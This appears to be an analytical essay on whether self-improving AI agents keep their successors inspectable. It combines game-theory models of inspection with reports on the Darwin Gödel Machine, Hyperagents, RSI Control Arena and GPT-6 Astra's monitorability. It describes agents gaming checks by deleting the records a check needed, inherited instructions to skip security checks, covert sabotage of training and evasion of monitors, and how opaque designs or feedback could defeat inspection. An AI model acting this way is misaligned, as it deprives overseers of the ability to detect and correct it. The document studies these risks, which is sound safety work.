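Repeating inspections also helps, because each one can then have a lower chance of discovering O. If the successor's working life is divided into ten equal periods, O does 3 units more work than L in each period, and cooperation is worth 5 units per period. The engineers inspect at the start of every period, and the rival leaves for good if they discover O. If each inspection has a 20% chance of discovering O, the agent can expect about 18 of the 50 units of cooperation, so O is worth about 148, less than L's 150. At 15%, O is worth about 153. The agent therefore prefers L if each inspection has at least an 18% chance of discovering O, compared with 60% for a single inspection.

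The calculation assumes that the agent chooses once, at the start. If it can replace L at any time, it has less to lose as the end of the agreement approaches. In the last period, it gains 3 units of work by switching to O and risks only 5 units of cooperation, so the inspection again needs a 60% chance of success to deter the switch. If inspections succeed 20% of the time, the agent does best to run L for six periods and O for the last four.

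An agreement without a fixed end avoids this. Suppose there is always a 90% chance that it continues for another period, so it lasts ten periods on average. L is then better if each inspection has more than about a 13% chance of success, and this threshold doesn't rise over time because there is never a known last period.

These figures assume that each inspection has an independent chance of finding O. If the engineers use the same method each time and O is built to evade that method, a hundred inspections are no more likely to find O than one is.

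The thresholds also rise if the gains from opacity grow, as they did in the argument that inspectability would be traded away. The table again uses a single chance of discovery per successor, but O's advantage now grows by 10% per generation.

| Generation | O's advantage | Discovery chance needed if cooperation stays worth 50 | Discovery chance needed if cooperation also grows by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
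| 1 | 30.0 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 36.3 | 73% | 60% |
| 5 | 43.9 | 88% | 60% |
| 7 | 53.1 | Even certain discovery isn't enough | 60% |

The argument from trade therefore works best between parties that grow at a similar pace. If the rival falls behind, its cooperation matters less and less to the agent. The chance of discovery would have to rise to offset this, but the rival's engineers will probably find it harder to discover O.

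### When the inspector weakens or leaves

Miller and colleagues accept a version of this problem. They think an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in existence would probably not change its goals to please others. But they think even the most powerful agent in the solar system might expect to meet equals from elsewhere one day, and might treat life on Earth well as a signal to those equals. The AI in our example has a more ordinary reason to stay readable, since other companies may want to deal with it after this rival has gone.

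The rival can also demand a lasting commitment while it is still strong. Suppose it will provide all 50 units of cooperation in the first half of the successor's life and then become too weak to matter. L does 50 units of work in each half, and O does 65. The agent would prefer to run L and then O, for 50 + 50 + 65 = 165 units. But if the rival cooperates only with an agent that has committed to staying readable permanently, the agent must choose between L throughout, for 150 units, and O throughout, for 130. It therefore accepts the commitment and stays readable even after the rival has become weak.

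The agent accepts only because the early cooperation is worth more than the 30 units it gives up over the successor's whole life. It also needs a way to bind itself, and a promise wouldn't be enough, as the AI in the paperclip story realised. The agent would have to give L a lasting preference for being inspectable, and the engineers would have to confirm that the preference is real.

Miller and colleagues also consider the possibility that the agent might cheat by hiding something in L that later restores the old goals. Once an AI has really changed its goals, it doesn't want to change back, so the AI in their story uses considerable computing power to look for anything its earlier self may have planted. L would therefore have its own reason to help the engineers search.

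### An agent's own reason to understand its successor

An agent may want a readable successor even if it has nobody to trade with. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons it threatens people. The more capable AI may have different goals, and it would be better at achieving them.

Salib thinks the obvious solution, giving the successor the same goals, is harder than it looks, because the goals an AI learns can differ from what its training rewarded. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all before opening the last chest.

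An AI that people trained to make paperclips might instead come to care about bending metal into paperclip shapes. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to care about casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would see it as a failure and a dangerous competitor.

The builder could copy the formula that determined its rewards, which is a short piece of code. But its learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, and it can't pass them on reliably unless it can interpret those parameters. Salib concludes that AIs of roughly human ability would probably delay improving themselves until they had solved this problem. During that delay, the rival's engineers would still be dealing with the AI they had already inspected. Salib doesn't claim that people would wait too, and a company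 could build an opaque successor against its AI's wishes.

This gives the agent a reason to avoid successors that it can't itself understand. Suppose it understands L completely, but there is a chance d that O has other goals and is worth nothing to the agent. Without a rival, L is worth 100 and O is worth 130(1 − d), so the agent builds L if d is more than about 23%.

But the agent can lower d without making O any easier for outsiders to read. If it develops private tools that reduce d to 5%, O is worth 123.5 and the agent builds it.

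Salib's argument therefore helps outsiders less the further the agent's understanding exceeds theirs. If an AI of about human ability studies its successor with published methods, it will often need a design that human engineers could study the same way. A far more capable AI could understand designs that no engineer can follow, so it could satisfy its concern for its own safety by building a successor that only it can understand.

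Salib also mentions safer ways for an AI to improve, such as running on faster hardware. Faster hardware would leave the program as readable as before, though engineers monitoring its reasoning would have less time to follow it.

One part of Salib's argument requires openness to outsiders. Even if every AI would rather not improve itself, each may fear that the others will. He suggests that AIs could overcome this problem better than people can, because they might show each other their code. He adds in a note that each AI would have to understand the relevant parts of the other's code, which may itself be hard. AIs that wanted to hold each other to a pause in self-improvement would have a reason to stay readable to one another, though not necessarily to human engineers.

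## What present AI systems show

A direct test of whether agents keep their successors inspectable would need an agent that values being inspectable and chooses its successor's design. If the agent does not value inspectability, its loss shows only that nothing was protecting it. If people choose the design, the result depends on what they want. Experiments with present systems generally lack one or both conditions, but they can still show whether more capable designs tend to be harder to inspect, and what happens to the means of inspection when people select AI systems for performance.

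### How far AI systems build their successors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one developer's estimate of how far AI has come in improving itself. OpenAI assesses its models for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, including AI self-improvement, against two thresholds, High and Critical. It rates GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI is judging its own product, and it cautions that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

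A model below that threshold can still change itself or other models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use experience to make lasting changes to themselves. It calls this recursive self-improvement when a system also revises the procedure that produces its later changes, even if people still approve each change. Researchers have already built small examples by this definition.

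Many of these systems keep the neural network fixed and change only the scaffold, which is the code, prompts, memory and tools around the network. Engineers can read the scaffold, but the network is mostly opaque. These agents therefore resemble the clear program that relies on an opaque tool for difficult decisions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent, a short Python program that lets a fixed language model run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

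1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, ten at first and as many as 200 for the best agents. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code.

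Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks the best agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in existing Python software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some agents became able to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or to attempt a task several times and let a model choose the best attempt. When Zhang and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. The successors were more capable, although the system never altered the network.

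Nothing in this procedure rewards an agent for readable code. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex logic that people can't interpret. They ran the agents in a sandbox with time limits, and people can trace every change through the archive. The changes they published are ordinary Python that a programmer can follow, but they come from only 80 rounds.

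In a further experiment, the selection favoured an agent that had disabled a check. The language model sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool, and Zhang and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they prevented this. The score relied on records that the agents' own code produced, and the agents were instructed not to change part of that record-keeping. One agent made real progress over 150 rounds and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes without solving the problem, because it had removed records that the check needed.

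The system selected agents only by score, so it ranked the agent that broke the rule in its instructions above the one that had made honest progress.

The automatic check no longer worked on the agent, but anyone who reads the change in the code can see what happened, and Zhang and colleagues print the lines responsible. This is a good reason for the rivals not to rely on a single method of inspection.

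Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agents, because agents that could see how it worked gamed the score more often. The rivals couldn't hide a gate that every agent carries a copy of.

None of this shows that an AI wanted to escape inspection. Nobody had given the system a goal of remaining checkable, and this was one agent in one run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a similar system might make itself more transparent if its evaluation rewarded transparency. They also suggest giving it a part that it can't modify. In the 2025 version, the agents already couldn't modify the program that keeps the archive and picks the parents, though one of the extensions that Zhang and colleagues propose would let them.

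### What later generations inherit

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure that covers an agent's whole line of descendants. If researchers could score inspectability automatically, such a measure could include it.

In another system, Hyperagents, one agent can rewrite both its own procedure for making improvements and a second agent that does the tasks. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave the system a flawed benchmark. Some of the tasks led it to write a standing instruction to skip a routine security check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks too. Further evolution on a clean benchmark did not remove the instruction, but evolution on one that explicitly penalised the insecure code did.

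A feature that makes agents harder to inspect could persist in the same way, as long as it doesn't lower their scores. Removing whatever first made the feature useful might not make the agents easier to inspect again. The rivals would have to measure inspectability in each generation and reject designs that lack it.

That measurement also has to stay outside the system's control. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which a system developed both its skills and the metrics for judging them. Once the researchers removed the fixed reference points, a metric for written reports passed nearly everything, even though a separate score for skill improved. A gate that agents can revise could become too lenient in the same way without anyone intending it.

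Selection can also work in favour of a constraint. ReSI, a method for improving the safety of language models, first rules out candidates that fall below thresholds for following instructions and helping with harmless requests. It then picks the remaining candidate with the largest gain in safety. The thresholds are set relative to the original model, so they don't slip from one round to the next. Four models each went through one to three accepted rounds. This is encouraging for the rivals' plan to hold every generation to the same standard, but three rounds are little evidence of what would happen over a hundred.

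Evidence from longer, better-controlled studies is scarce. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 114 studies, in 26 of which researchers claimed to have improved a procedure for making improvements. Only four of those 26 compared the old and new procedures from identical starting points and with equal budgets. Pu and colleagues also examined six systems that reuse a revised procedure, and found more direct evidence about capability than about whether constraints and human control survive together over time.

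One recommendation is to run two copies of an agent from the same state, one with the old procedure and one with the new, and test the later generations from outside. A run should fail if any generation breaks a mandatory requirement at a scheduled check, even if the first and last generations pass. Researchers could use this method to study inspectability by having the same inspectors answer the same questions about every generation.

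Outside inspectors would have to look at more than the part of an agent that is easiest to read. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a small language model a written description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty, then replaced it with one that stressed quick, decisive action. The agent stored memories of users who preferred speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place.

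A second model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the quick, decisive style. The careful agent scored 2.0, the edited agent with its memories 7.0, and the restored agent 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

An engineer who compared only the descriptions would have concluded that the agent was back to normal. The experiment used just five tasks and involved no choice of successor, so the exact figure means little. But the experiment illustrates why an inspection has to cover everything the agent relies on. The engineer could also have read the memories, but Tallam points out that reading a memory doesn't reveal how strongly it will affect later decisions.

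### When models train or check other models

RSI Control Arena, another test that Pu and colleagues describe, is closer to the rivals' situation because the AI trains its successor. It tests whether the AI can secretly sabotage that training. Some attacks succeeded without lowering performance on the assigned task. Monitors detected more sabotage when they could read the AI's reasoning, but they still missed some attacks.

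These results concern what such an AI could do without being caught, not what it would prefer to build. They also give the rivals a reason to inspect the builder while it works, as well as the finished successor. If the engineers can follow the builder's reasoning, they are more likely to notice a hidden flaw that they would miss in the successor itself.

PostTrainBench measures how well AI agents can train a language model on their own with limited computing power. Its evaluators observed cases where material for the final test had contaminated the work, and cases where one saved model had been swapped for another without authorisation. The rival's engineers would face the same kind of swap if they examined L while the agent prepared to run O.

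A rival may not be able to solve this by using many AI inspectors. Pu and colleagues warn that additional judges add less than one might expect when they make the same mistakes. Similarly, repeated inspections add little if they all use a method that O can evade.

Inspectors can also reveal too much when they explain a rejection. In one study that Pu and colleagues cite, research agents instructed to evade review adapted to the reviewers' detailed feedback without further training. Engineers who tell the agent exactly why they rejected O may therefore help it design a version that they would wrongly accept.

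### Readable reasoning from one model to the next

The best evidence comparing successive frontier models concerns monitoring. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and another model can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the main tests, a monitoring model answers a question about what Astra or Sol did during a task, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. Its score is the rate at which it is right when the behaviour is present, multiplied by its rate when the behaviour is absent. A monitor that is right 90% of the time in both cases scores 0.81, and one that guesses by coin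 toss scores 0.25.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, and monitors that saw everything generally did worse too. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less, since a short or empty chain of thought often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. On several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when the two models wrote equally long chains. It remained on two others, including one about destructive actions, because Astra gave reasons that seemed independent of what had influenced it.

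Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with the other model, but this doesn't always mean Astra was more open. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures as instructed, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them less skilfully.

OpenAI also tested whether models can control their own chains of thought, for instance by asking them to reason without using certain words. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either, so a low score is reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a similar test. It also measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written reasoning, expressing the difficulty as a time horizon based on how long problems take people.

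| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, medium-length chains) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (UK AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon for mathematics without written reasoning (UK AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

UK AISI notes that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the last figure. The institute had limited time, did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and makes no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

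Its testers also relied on summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% of these were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's own monitors don't have this problem, so a model can be much easier for its developer to monitor than for an outsider. The rivals' agreement depends on what the outsider can see.

OpenAI's more alarming results come mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. In its alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text, and concludes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that written reasoning can help with a forbidden plan without revealing it. For example, someone plotting a revolution can write down train times in a notebook even if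 the secret police will read it.

### Why the reasoning became harder to monitor

People at OpenAI, not Sol, decided how to train Astra and whether to release it, so the decline doesn't show that an agent gave up inspectability for a more capable successor. It may still support the premise that better designs are harder to inspect, which is part of the argument that an agent would do so.

That depends on what caused the decline, which is in dispute. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, who attributes it to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or to training that directly targeted the chain of thought. The post accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline, but probably not all of it. By its estimate, Astra's general capabilities would predict a time horizon without written reasoning of 5 to 9 minutes, well below the actual 30.9.

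One possible contributor is a technique called recurrent depth, which Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*. An ordinary reasoning model writes down a step and reads it back before continuing. With recurrent depth, the model passes its internal results through the same part of the network several times without writing anything down. Kahn reports studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hiding some of the reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues say they limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible.

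If recurrent depth caused most of the loss in readability, developers could restore some of it by accepting higher costs. If Korbak is right, the outlook for the rivals is worse, because reasoning could become harder to monitor with each more capable model, even if nobody wants this. The weak link between capability and monitorability in smaller models is some evidence against a general rule, and one pair of frontier models isn't enough to settle the question.

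*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra tends to write less when it is doing something it shouldn't and knows that a monitor reads its reasoning. This looks a little like a preference about being watched, but OpenAI had told Astra to misbehave in that test. The test also concerned Astra's own reasoning and gave it no say in how its successor would work.

OpenAI's position is closer to that of the agent choosing between L and O. The company calls monitorable reasoning a core goal of its research, but it also wants a capable product, and it released the less monitorable model because other tests made it confident enough to do so. It says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are well aligned. The system card doesn't specify that limit.

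Other companies may have different limits or none. Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might use recurrent depth more heavily. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning, with precise technical specifications.

Developers have a practical reason to want such a standard. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, notes that investigators relied heavily on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models had attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. But a standard for developers would not by itself determine what an AI does when it designs a model. OpenAI's limit is a commitment about which models the company will accept, not an instruction to Astra about the models it helps build.
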